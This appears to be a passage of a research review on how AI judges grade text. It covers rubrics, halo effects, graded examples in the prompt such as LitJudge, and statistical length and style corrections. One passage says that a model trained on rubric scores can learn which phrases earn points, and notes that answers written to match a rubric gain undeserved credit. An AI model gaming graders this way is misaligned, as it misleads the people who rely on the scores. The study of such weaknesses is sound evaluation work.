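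Splitting the grade never helped GPT-4.1, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. It did seem to help weaker models with long lists. On the biology questions, checking items one at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. The split rubrics for essays and harmful requests may have failed because the researchers chose the weights using only 85 artificial examples, rather than because of the splitting. Dev and colleagues suspect that both this method and DSPy overfit artificial data.

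A more detailed rubric can also improve a judge's agreement with human graders on a single overall score while reducing it on separate scores. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave judges either just the names of the criteria or a full description of every level. With the full description, the weighted kappa between Llama 3.1 70B and human graders rose from 0.53 to 0.60 on essays with one overall score, but fell from 0.32 to 0.24 on a set with six separate scores and from 0.41 to 0.39 on a set with three. The other four models also improved on the single-score essays and did worse on the set with three scores, but only one of them did worse on the set with six.

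The choice of criteria also determines how much polish counts. Of the six criteria in the second set, five concern language, such as grammar and vocabulary, and only one concerns how the essay holds together. That balance is reasonable for a test of English learners, but an average of the six would be a poor measure of reasoning. The judges also marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did. With a rubric, a developer can at least see this and reduce the weight of those criteria.

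General criteria have had small effects on accuracy as well. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six judges on 1,056 pairs of answers. Giving the judges rubrics written by a language model changed their accuracy by −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. Similarly, in Soumik's experiments with Markdown, a combined prompt with five general criteria left the judges' style bias almost unchanged.

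### Scales and criteria fixed in advance

Once a developer has chosen the criteria, the judge needs a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. The study shows that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable, especially for open-ended writing, where changing the scale also changed how individual models rated the same texts. It doesn't show that fewer levels are better, because the best scale varied between tasks and the graders could use fractions on all three.

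A coarser scale wouldn't remove a preference for polish. Suppose polish adds 4 points on a 100-point scale. If the developer replaces that scale with five levels of 20 points each, the extra 4 points will push about one text in five over a boundary. Those texts will gain 20 points and the rest will gain none, so the average gain is still 4 points.

Fixing the criteria before the judge compares any answers has a clearer benefit. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, suspected that judges change their standards depending on which two answers they see. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. Their first measure is the share of the 15 pairs for which the two verdicts conflict:

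$$IPI = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\{y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\}$$

The verdict *y_ij* is 1 if the judge prefers answer *i*, −1 if it prefers answer *j*, and 0 for a tie. The second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of all six answers.

Feng and colleagues then had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. On answers of similar quality, this reduced the first measure by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. The improvement supports their suspicion about shifting standards, but both measures track consistency, not style bias. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have perfect scores on both. A judge that favours headings could also write "well organised" into its own rubric and then reward headings more consistently.

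### Facts that a judge can check

Rubrics work best when the criteria are facts a judge can look for. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to investigate ten computers after a staged cyberattack, then report what had happened and how to repair the damage. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the reports, such as whether the agent had found a particular program the attackers had left behind. At each checkpoint, a report could earn up to three points for finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause, and up to two more for a correct and complete repair plan.

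Three AI judges scored the reports, and the researchers averaged their scores. A security expert then graded a sample of 60 checkpoints, with ten agents' attempts at each, without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's and judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and a weighted kappa of 0.94, and were within one point of each other at 98% of the checkpoints.

This is much closer than the agreement on essays, but the rubric may not be the only reason. An agent that misses a program entirely is easy to tell apart from one that finds it, and such clear differences raise a correlation. One point is also a large margin on scales that only go up to two or three. There was only one expert, and the researchers did not test the judges without the checkpoints. They also did not report agreement separately for the less concrete checkpoints, such as how thorough an investigation was, where polish would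 have more influence.

There are still good reasons to use a rubric for facts. The experts had staged the attacks, so they could list what a good report should contain before reading any. A confident tone doesn't change whether a report names a particular file. Judges also often fail to notice what a text leaves out, and a checklist should help by giving them specific points to look for.

Insight is harder to list in advance, because a good idea may be one that the rubric's author hadn't thought of. A criterion such as "offers an original interpretation" leaves the judge to decide what is original and whether the interpretation is sound, so the judge again relies on the general impression that the rubric was supposed to replace. *Autorubric* (2026) presents a general framework for grading with rubrics that has no specific correction for a preference for length, and it acknowledges that some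 qualities don't fit yes/no checks.

Law falls in between, because an answer has to apply known rules but more than one conclusion is often defensible. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI judges grade legal writing, concludes that task-specific rubrics bring judges closer to human graders than any other method does. The evidence is limited, because the studies compared judges with different kinds of human grades and seldom reported how well the human graders agreed with one another. Nagl also notes that human grades for legal answers rise with length and jargon, so a judge that agrees more closely with human graders may be no less biased toward style.

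HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, is a larger example. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites the test as a typical case of experts defining what a judge should assess. In OpenAI's own comparison, a GPT-4.1 judge agreed with physicians about whether an answer met a criterion roughly as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is encouraging for expert-written rubrics, but it too measures agreement rather than the effect of presentation. To measure that effect, researchers would need to restyle the same medical answers and have the judge score them with and without the physicians' criteria.

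Even a judge that applies every check correctly can reward length if the rubric only adds points for what an answer includes. A chatbot can then mention everything that might be relevant and collect points by luck. For example, an answer that lists 20 possible causes of a headache is more likely to include the three on the rubric than one that carefully explains two. The rubric's author can counter this by deducting points for irrelevant or wrong statements, or by requiring the answer to say which causes are most likely.

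### One impression across several scores

Separate criteria are useful only if the judge scores each one independently. People often let one strong impression influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. An essay might get a higher mark for evidence because it reads well.

A small halo effect can undo much of what a rubric is meant to achieve. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, including clarity, and polish adds one point to the clarity score. The average then rises by 0.2 points. If the good impression also adds half a point to each of the other four scores, the average rises by 0.6 points instead.

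In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in 12 judges from four companies. The judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five criteria worth 200 points each. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of each criterion, then measured halo as how strongly the remaining variation in scores was correlated across criteria.

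The judges had an average halo of 0.26, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters on a different set of essays. But the gap reversed when judges and people scored the same essays on the same criteria. On one set of English essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the judges' median was 0.37, while the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli therefore found no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained people, and considers the question open. Fitting a judge to human scores on each criterion could increase its halo.

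The most direct remedy is to ask about one criterion at a time. In a test on six of the cheaper judges, scoring each criterion in a separate request lowered the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests in its main experiments for this reason. Separate requests could also reduce interference between criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt, even though the answer is the same.

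Separate requests can also create errors. Li, Wang and colleagues tested judges on role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults. A judge that considered all the criteria together found no more than about 15 faults, even when there were more. A judge that considered them one at a time didn't have this limit, but it reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. Small errors like these can add up across many criteria, which may partly explain why split grades were often less accurate in RAND's study. Human graders may also have formed an overall impression first, in which case a judge that separated the criteria would match their totals less closely.

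### The same rubric with different judges

A shared rubric doesn't make judges equally strict. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored an average of 30 points above the human reference on the 1,000-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. This 219-point gap is more than one full level on each of the five criteria. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, because overall strictness doesn't affect correlation. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judge was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

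Scores can change almost as much between versions of a model. Average scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 points between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. In four of five such comparisons, agreement with the human scores changed too. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, the judges' order of strictness also changed considerably (a rank correlation of 0.56), but paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric barely changed it (0.89).

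Differences in strictness can be mistaken for style bias. If a developer scored plain essays with Sonnet 4.5 and polished versions with Sonnet 4.6, the polished essays would seem to lose 133 points for their style. Tests of a rubric therefore need to use the same model version and wording throughout.

### Criteria met in form only

An answer can satisfy the wording of a criterion without having the quality that the criterion's author wanted. The polished answer about school breakfasts did this by mentioning confounding factors without naming one. If the judge has to quote the passage it gives each point for, undeserved points are easier to find. But Nagl points out that a quotation shows only where the passage is, and somebody still has to decide whether it meets the criterion. Nagl also concludes that no judge with a rubric is yet robust to manipulation.

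Li, Wang and colleagues came close to testing this problem directly. They told a model to rewrite the weaker answer in each pair to appeal more to the rubric without changing the answer's meaning. On these pairs, all six judges were less accurate with the rubric than without it, by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the rubrics gave no protection against answers written to match them. A language model wrote the rubrics, so the result may not apply to precise checks written by experts. The problem could get worse when developers train a model on rubric scores, because the model can learn which phrases earn points.

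Deducting points for specific faults seemed to make some judges less prone to inflating scores. In creative writing, where the rubric used broad criteria, Li, Wang and colleagues rewrote stories to exploit qualities that the rubric had left out. Depending on the judge, 15% to 29% of the stories then gained at least half a point, compared with 4% to 19% without the rewriting. In role-play, where the rubric used specific deductions, similar rewriting had almost no effect on three ordinary models. But it roughly doubled the rate of inflated scores for two reasoning models, from 15% to 30% for QwQ-32B and from 13% to 25% for DeepSeek-R1.

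### Qualities nobody wrote down

A judge given a list of criteria tends to overlook what isn't on it. A rubric for a history essay might reward a clear thesis, three sources and a counter-argument. An essay that showed a standard source was forged could then lose a point for using only two sources and get no credit for the discovery. Adding more criteria fills some of these gaps, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that each addition also creates more ways for the criteria to interfere with one another.

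Law examiners often face this problem. Under German examination law, a grader must not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer. Nagl found no study testing whether AI judges could follow this rule. He proposes that rubrics give credit for the quality of arguments, include alternative routes to a solution and flag unexpected routes for a human examiner. This would make the rubric fairer to original work but leave the hardest decisions to people.

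People may not know all their criteria until they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed developers as they graded language model outputs and used those grades to build automatic checks. The developers needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret old ones. Because of this effect, which the researchers call criteria drift, the first and last grades in a calibration set may follow different standards, even if one person gave them all.

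A fixed rubric makes a judge more consistent, but fixing it before anyone has read an answer is risky because of criteria drift, the tendency of graders to change their criteria as they read. A developer can reduce this risk and keep some of the consistency by having experts grade a varied sample first and revise the criteria as they go. The experts then fix the rubric and grade the early answers again. The sample should include plain, insightful answers as well as polished ones, because experts who see only polished work may never notice that a criterion such as "develops a sophisticated argument" rewards the wrong thing.

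## Human-graded examples shown to the judge

Because graders can't always put their standards into words, a developer can instead show the judge texts that people have already graded and leave it to infer the standard. The judge's weights don't change. The examples simply become part of the context *C* in the prompt:

$$C = \text{instructions} \oplus (x_1, h_1) \oplus \dots \oplus (x_k, h_k)$$

Here each *x_i* is an example text, *h_i* is its human grade, and *k* is the number of examples.

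The judge has to infer why each text got its grade. Since deep texts are often well formatted too, it can learn to favor formatting even from correctly graded examples.

### From human grades to a prompt

The developer first splits the calibration set into two parts. One supplies examples for the judge, and the other stays hidden from the judge to test it. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, did this separately for each of 32 trained annotators because they wanted the judge to predict individual verdicts instead of an average. Each annotator compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could declare no preference. The researchers used 40 of each annotator's verdicts as a pool of examples and tested the judge on the other 60.

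The judge saw one, two, four or eight examples at a time. He and colleagues drew them at random but balanced them so that, as far as possible, half showed a preference and half did not. Without this balance, a judge might learn little more than which verdict is most common.

Showing the judge human-graded examples raised its accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points. The largest gains came when each example included the annotator's spoken explanation, recorded after the task. Adding a log of what the annotator had clicked and read often lowered accuracy. Explanations could be especially useful against style bias, because they can show the judge whether the annotator preferred a text for its evidence or its tone.

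The 9.9 points is the best result from many combinations of model, number of examples and type of example, all compared on the same 60 verdicts, so some of its advantage is probably luck. A safer procedure uses three sets: one to supply examples, one to choose between versions of the prompt, and one kept for the final check. He and colleagues also drew the examples only once for each annotator and setting, so they could not measure how much the results would change with another draw.

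*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), the academic paper on the OpRaise essays, describes the choice of examples as a known source of large differences in performance, though its own judges saw none. It also cites earlier work in which GPT-4 came close to human agreement on short essays by language learners only after seeing graded examples, and still did worse than a conventional scoring program trained on graded essays. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), examples in the prompt performed poorly compared with statistical corrections of the judges' scores.

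### Fixed and retrieved examples

A developer can show the judge the same examples every time. The judge then grades every text against the same standard, and the developer can check each example by hand and make sure that some are conflict pairs. But a graded essay on photosynthesis may not help the judge much in grading an essay on memory.

The alternative is to search the pool for the graded texts most similar to each new one. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), which tests how well LLMs judge whether documents are relevant to a search query, describes an earlier comparison of seven ways to choose examples for a small Llama model, which favoured using many examples from the same query. The paper notes that this is impractical for a large collection because people would have to grade examples for every query. A university that sets new essay questions each year would have the same problem.

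Similar examples can also sway a verdict in two opposite directions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a policy and three past cases, then had them decide refund requests and similar claims. The requests were close calls, and the past cases were near-copies of them. When the researchers switched the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 41.7 percentage points more requests. The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, the model approved 26.2 points fewer requests after reading three cases that deserved approval than after three that deserved denial. This may be because the new request looked weak beside the strong cases.

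When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9, while strong facts in those cases still lowered approval by 22 points. If grading works the same way, a high grade on a very similar essay would pull the new essay's grade up, but an excellent essay on another question might only make the new one look poor. Yao and colleagues did not test graded texts, but a developer could do so by changing only the grades on the examples, and then only the texts.

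How the search defines similarity should also affect the judge's preference for polish. If it matches essays by topic, the highest-graded examples may also be the best presented. Matching by presentation would instead show a heavily formatted essay beside other heavily formatted essays with both high and low grades, so formatting couldn't explain the difference in their grades.

### A judge for literature reviews

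The strongest result for this method comes from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared pairs of anonymous literature review drafts, some written by people and the rest by nine AI systems. They answered five questions about each pair: which draft had better coverage of the literature, support for its claims, organisation of the field and suggestions for research, and which would be more useful overall as a starting point. In the guidelines, the researchers warned them not to overvalue fluent prose, long reference lists or generic ideas for future work. The researchers collected about 3,000 judgments, each with answers to all five questions.

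The experts rated human drafts highest on overall utility, at 1,669, compared with 1,449 for GPT-5.2, the best AI system. AI drafts won only 23% of their decisive comparisons with human ones. The researchers then asked the open model Qwen3-235B to judge 500 of the comparisons without examples. Based on its verdicts, GPT-5.2 had a rating of 2,490 and human drafts had 310, placing them eighth out of ten.

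The judge ranked the AI drafts much as the experts did, but it greatly undervalued the human drafts. The published ratings from the experts and the judge have a rank correlation of 0.64 across all ten entrants, but 0.97 without the human drafts. (Zhao and colleagues report 0.467 for all ten, perhaps because they calculated the experts' ranking from the 500 comparisons alone.)

LitJudge, the calibrated version, is the same model with retrieved examples in its prompt. For each new pair, a program reduces the drafts to their headings and opening sentences, maps how the paragraphs relate, and finds up to three earlier comparisons with a similar structure. These examples are meant to help with the question about organisation. Up to three more come from the closest topics and are meant to help with coverage and support for claims. Each example contains both drafts and the experts' five verdicts.

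For research suggestions, the prompt instead includes three "gap anchors", which are gaps or future directions taken from human-written drafts. An anchor might say, for instance, that nobody has tested a popular measure on patients from more than one hospital. To avoid three versions of the same idea, LitJudge selects anchors by maximal marginal relevance, which in its standard form chooses the next anchor *a* by maximising:

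$$\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(a, q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\mathrm{sim}(a, s)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the topic *q*, and the second penalises similarity to any anchor already in the chosen set *S*. The weight *λ* sets the balance between them.

The experts also wrote down their reasons, but LitJudge's prompt contains only their verdicts. Since explanations brought the largest gains in He and colleagues' experiments, adding the experts' reasons might improve LitJudge further.

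### What LitJudge's results establish

With LitJudge, the rank correlation on overall utility rose from 0.467 to 0.792. The table also shows results for three other judge models and for a control in which Qwen saw the same number of randomly chosen examples.

| Judge | Examples | Structure | Research suggestions | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 0.467 | 0.430 | 0.467 |
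| Qwen3-235B | Random | 0.583 | 0.737 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-235B | LitJudge | 0.649 | 0.842 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.770 |
| GPT-5.4 | LitJudge | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0.704 | 0.758 | 0.809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LitJudge | 0.842 | 0.900 | 0.976 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 0.576 | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | LitJudge | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.673 |

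Random examples account for about half of Qwen's improvement on overall utility and three quarters of its improvement on research suggestions. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing any graded examples at all, though the careful retrieval that Zhao and colleagues emphasise did add something. They did not remove the structural matches, topic matches and anchors one at a time, so each one's contribution is unknown. The choice of judge mattered as much as the examples, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any examples did slightly better on overall utility than Qwen with LitJudge.

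Because the ranking has only ten entrants, the position of the human drafts has a large effect on the correlation. Spearman's formula is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between an entrant's two ranks and *n* is the number of entrants. Suppose a judge put the human drafts sixth and kept the other nine in the experts' order. The human drafts would be five places too low and five systems would each be one place too high, so the sum would be 30 and the correlation 0.82. Qwen's 0.792 is therefore possible even if LitJudge still put the human drafts as low as sixth. Claude's 0.976 is only possible if they came first or second. With a strong enough judge, then, the method seems to have corrected the main error.

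Zhao and colleagues report that LitJudge's improvement carried over to held-out AI subfields, about 20% of the total. In a pilot study in biology, the correlation on overall utility rose from 0.59 to 0.88. They did not report a test on unseen systems. The biology study used many of the same AI systems as the main study. Experts also rated two specialised review-writing systems, but there are no LitJudge results for those.

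The missing test matters because LitJudge could have learned to tell human drafts from the others. Human drafts won most of their comparisons, so the examples would usually show them winning. A judge could then raise its correlation by favouring whichever draft reads more like the winners in its prompt, whether or not it is deeper. The anchors could have a similar effect, because they come only from human drafts. Zhao and colleagues describe no rule against taking an anchor from one of the two drafts being compared. If that happened, the prompt would present that draft's own suggestions to the judge as models of good work.

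They also did not measure style bias directly. They interpret the uncalibrated judge's errors as a preference for surface polish, which is plausible, but human and AI drafts differ in content as well as style. An earlier version of *LitReview Arena* acknowledged that such comparisons don't fully separate the two. Researchers could separate them by rewriting the human drafts in GPT-5.2's style, keeping the content the same, and checking whether LitJudge's verdicts change.

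The results also don't show how often LitJudge gets an individual pair right. The uncalibrated judge matched 60.6% of the experts' verdicts on overall utility. One passage calls LitJudge's figures agreement accuracy too, but they are the rank correlations in the table. A judge can rank systems almost perfectly and still give many wrong verdicts on individual drafts.

### A judge of short stories

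A judge shown human-graded examples failed badly in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The study concerns five qualities of fiction: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The calibration set had 97 stories, written by people on Reddit or by language models from around 2023. Five readers rated every story from 1 to 5 on each quality.

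The researchers took examples from 20% of the stories and tested the judge on the other 80%. To choose examples, they grouped stories with similar patterns of scores and picked representatives from the groups. The examples therefore varied in quality, but the method didn't ensure that they included plain, deep stories or polished, shallow ones. Every prompt included the same five to ten examples.

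The researchers tested several versions of the judge, based on two Llama models and Qwen3.5. The best single version had an average correlation of 0.606 with the readers' ratings. The researchers then used whichever version was best for each quality, which raised the average to 0.644. They acknowledge that this figure is probably too high, because they chose the versions and measured the result on the same stories. An earlier judge without examples reached about 0.51, but it used GPT-4o, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement.

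The new test had 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long. In 40 pairs, GPT-5 and GPT-4o wrote from the same premise, and in the other 20 the writers were DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 and R1 are reasoning models. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair without knowing which models wrote the stories. The judge scored each story separately, and the story with the higher average score counted as the judge's choice.

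| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic effort, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

All five versions used in the final judge showed the bias. Excluding ties, each favoured the reasoning model in 87% to 99% of its comparisons on individual qualities, although three of the five were the same Llama model with different prompts.

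Sentence length explains part of the pattern. Across the 120 stories, the judge tended to give higher scores on most qualities to stories with shorter sentences, and the correlation between sentence length and engagement score was −0.70. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. But readers also tended to prefer the GPT story with shorter sentences. The two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost equal length, yet the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. R1's stories were longer, but within pairs the judge tended to give longer stories lower scores, so a simple preference for length doesn't explain the result either.

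### What the readers' disagreement changes

The readers hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070 across the five qualities and overall preference. Two readers preferred the same story overall only 51.9% of the time, and random guessing would give about 50%. The researchers checked reading times and the effect of leaving out each reader, and found no sign of careless work. They think the readers valued different things, such as clear narration or emotional immediacy.

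This disagreement makes the gap between 55.2% and 98.3% less informative than it looks, because the first figure counts individual votes and the second counts one decision per pair. Suppose GPT-5's story were better in every pair, but each reader had only a 60% chance of noticing. GPT-5 would get 60% of the readers' votes, while a perfect judge would choose it 100% of the time. The results for the GPT pairs are almost exactly these, so the percentages alone aren't enough to show that the judge was wrong.

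The DeepSeek pairs are stronger evidence. Random disagreement moves a share of votes towards 50% but not past it, so it can't easily explain why a writer that is nearly always better gets only 43%. The plausible range for that figure is 27% to 58%, so it could still be due to chance. But the judge also agreed with the majority of readers in only 6 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs.

The judge made its clearest error on one of the three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. They preferred V3's story. One reader praised its imagery and dialogue, and complained that R1's story took too long to reach the premise. The judge chose R1's story and scored it higher on engagement, although no reader had found it more engaging. The two stories had sentences of almost the same length.

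### Why the two judges performed differently

The two cases differ in several ways at once, so a comparison can't isolate a single cause.

| | LitJudge | Story judge |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Retrieved for each pair | Fixed |
| Writers in the calibration set | The same ten entrants as in the test | People and models from around 2023 |
| Writers in the test | The same ten entrants | GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
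| Two people agree on overall preference | 86.1% | 51.9% |
| Measure of success | Ranking of entrants | Choice in each pair |

The evidence supports the idea that the calibration set for stories was too easy. It mixed strong and weak writing, and ratings averaged over five readers had a reliability of 0.60. For the new pairs, the equivalent figure was about 0.27. When texts are closer in quality, a judge's correlation with people falls even if the judge itself hasn't changed:

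$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Here *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the spread of quality among the new texts divided by the original spread. If the new stories varied only a third as much in quality, a correlation of 0.644 would fall to 0.27.

A smaller gap in quality would by itself make a judge err in both directions, but this judge nearly always chose the reasoning model. A small style bias that the calibration set didn't reveal could explain why. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 points for some feature of a reasoning model's prose, which is about the average advantage the story judge gave. That bonus wouldn't change the winner between two stories that differ by 1.5 points in quality, but it could if they differed by 0.2. The same judge could therefore look well calibrated on the old stories and still favor the reasoning model almost every time on the new ones. However,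 the researchers did not identify such a feature, and the judge may have been responding to content instead of style.

It is also unclear whether the examples created the bias, reduced it or made no difference, because the researchers did not run the same judges on the new pairs without examples. Old examples are a plausible cause of the failure, since none of them showed what readers thought of GPT-5's prose, whereas LitJudge's examples included verdicts on the systems it was ranking. The role of this distribution shift remains a conjecture until someone reruns the test with graded stories by the newer models in place of the old examples.

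It is also unclear whether retrieval explains LitJudge's success. Retrieved examples worked better than random ones for one judge model on literature reviews, but nobody has tried retrieval on the stories.

Agreement among graders seems to help, because it gives the judge a common standard to learn. But LitJudge with Qwen improved most on research suggestions, where two experts agreed only 55.6% of the time. This may be possible because individual disagreements can cancel out in a ranking of systems.

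The contrast could also look larger than it is because the two measures of success differ. If the story judge were scored only on which model readers preferred in each match-up, it would have been right about GPT-5 both times and wrong only about DeepSeek. A ranking shows that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o, but not that the judge chose GPT-5 in every pair while readers gave it about 60% of their votes. LitJudge's high rank correlations could hide similarly exaggerated preferences.

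## Correcting scores with statistics after the verdict

A developer can also correct the results afterwards, without changing the judge or its prompt. Some corrections adjust each verdict for a feature such as length. Others adjust only a total, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that the judge accepts. These corrections take few resources, and most work even without access to the model's weights. It is hard to estimate how much polish affected the verdicts, because longer and better-organised texts are often better.

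### Setting the difference in length to zero

The best-known correction, from 2024, is for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better, and the chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Developers could raise a win rate just by making their chatbot write more.

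Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were always equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{len_m - len_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here *m* is the chatbot, *b* is the baseline, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The *θ* terms represent each model's quality, and *γ_x* represents the difficulty of the instruction. The weight *φ_m* measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Dividing the length difference by *s*, the standard deviation of those differences, puts it on a common scale, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less.

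The corrected win rate is the win rate recalculated with the length term set to zero. For example, leaving difficulty aside, a chatbot with a quality term of −0.2 and a length term of +0.6 wins about 60% of the time. Without the length term, it wins 45%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling chatbots to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the win rates under each instruction.

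| Chatbot | Original, concise → detailed | Corrected, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |

The gap almost vanished for Mixtral and shrank a lot for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4 it fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 it grew slightly. The relative variation reported by Dubois and colleagues fell from 25% to 10%, partly because most of these models have higher win rates after the correction. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since an answer that goes into as much detail as possible can tell the reader more.

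Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Those voters also favor longer answers, so a closer match with them does not prove that the corrected score measures depth.

The correction also created a loophole. A developer could cut answers short on the questions their chatbot handled badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness, and setting the length term to zero would raise the chatbot's score. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this with a mild penalty on large values of *φ_m*, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's quality before attributing them to length.

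A related problem arises without any cheating. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs some long and some short answers from every chatbot. If a chatbot writes only long answers, there is no data on how its short ones would fare, so the corrected win rate is an extrapolation, which AlpacaEval does not check for.

### Style control on a public leaderboard

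Chatbot Arena added a similar correction to its leaderboard in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a regression that, like the one in *Polyrating*, separates a chatbot's strength from the effects of style. The features are an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the regression uses the relative difference:

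$$z = \frac{len_A - len_B}{len_A + len_B}$$

A 20-token gap is 0.02 on this scale for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. These verdicts are human votes, but a developer can run the same regression on an AI judge's verdicts.

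*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features because newer chatbots seemed more expressive. The regression still corrects only for the kinds of polish someone has thought to include. Each addition also raises the same doubt as before, since a warm tone, for example, may go with better answers. Li and colleagues give the example of a question that needs step-by-step reasoning. Writing out the steps makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression can't separate these effects.

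### When longer texts really are deeper

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *L* be a text's length and *D* its depth, and let the judge add half a point for each unit of length:

$$V = D + 0.5L$$

Longer texts also tend to be deeper, with random variation *ε* that is unrelated to length:

$$D = 0.6L + \varepsilon$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

$$V = 1.1L + \varepsilon$$

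Regressing the verdicts on length therefore gives a weight of 1.1. Of this, 0.5 is style bias and 0.6 reflects real depth, so subtracting 1.1*L* removes the credit for depth along with the bias.

The table applies this to two texts.

| Text | Length | Depth | Judge's score | Score after subtracting 1.1*L* | Score after subtracting 0.5*L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
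| Long | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The long text is deeper, and the uncorrected judge correctly ranks it first, though by too wide a margin. The regression's correction reverses that ranking. This over-correction happens even with exact arithmetic and an arbitrarily large sample.

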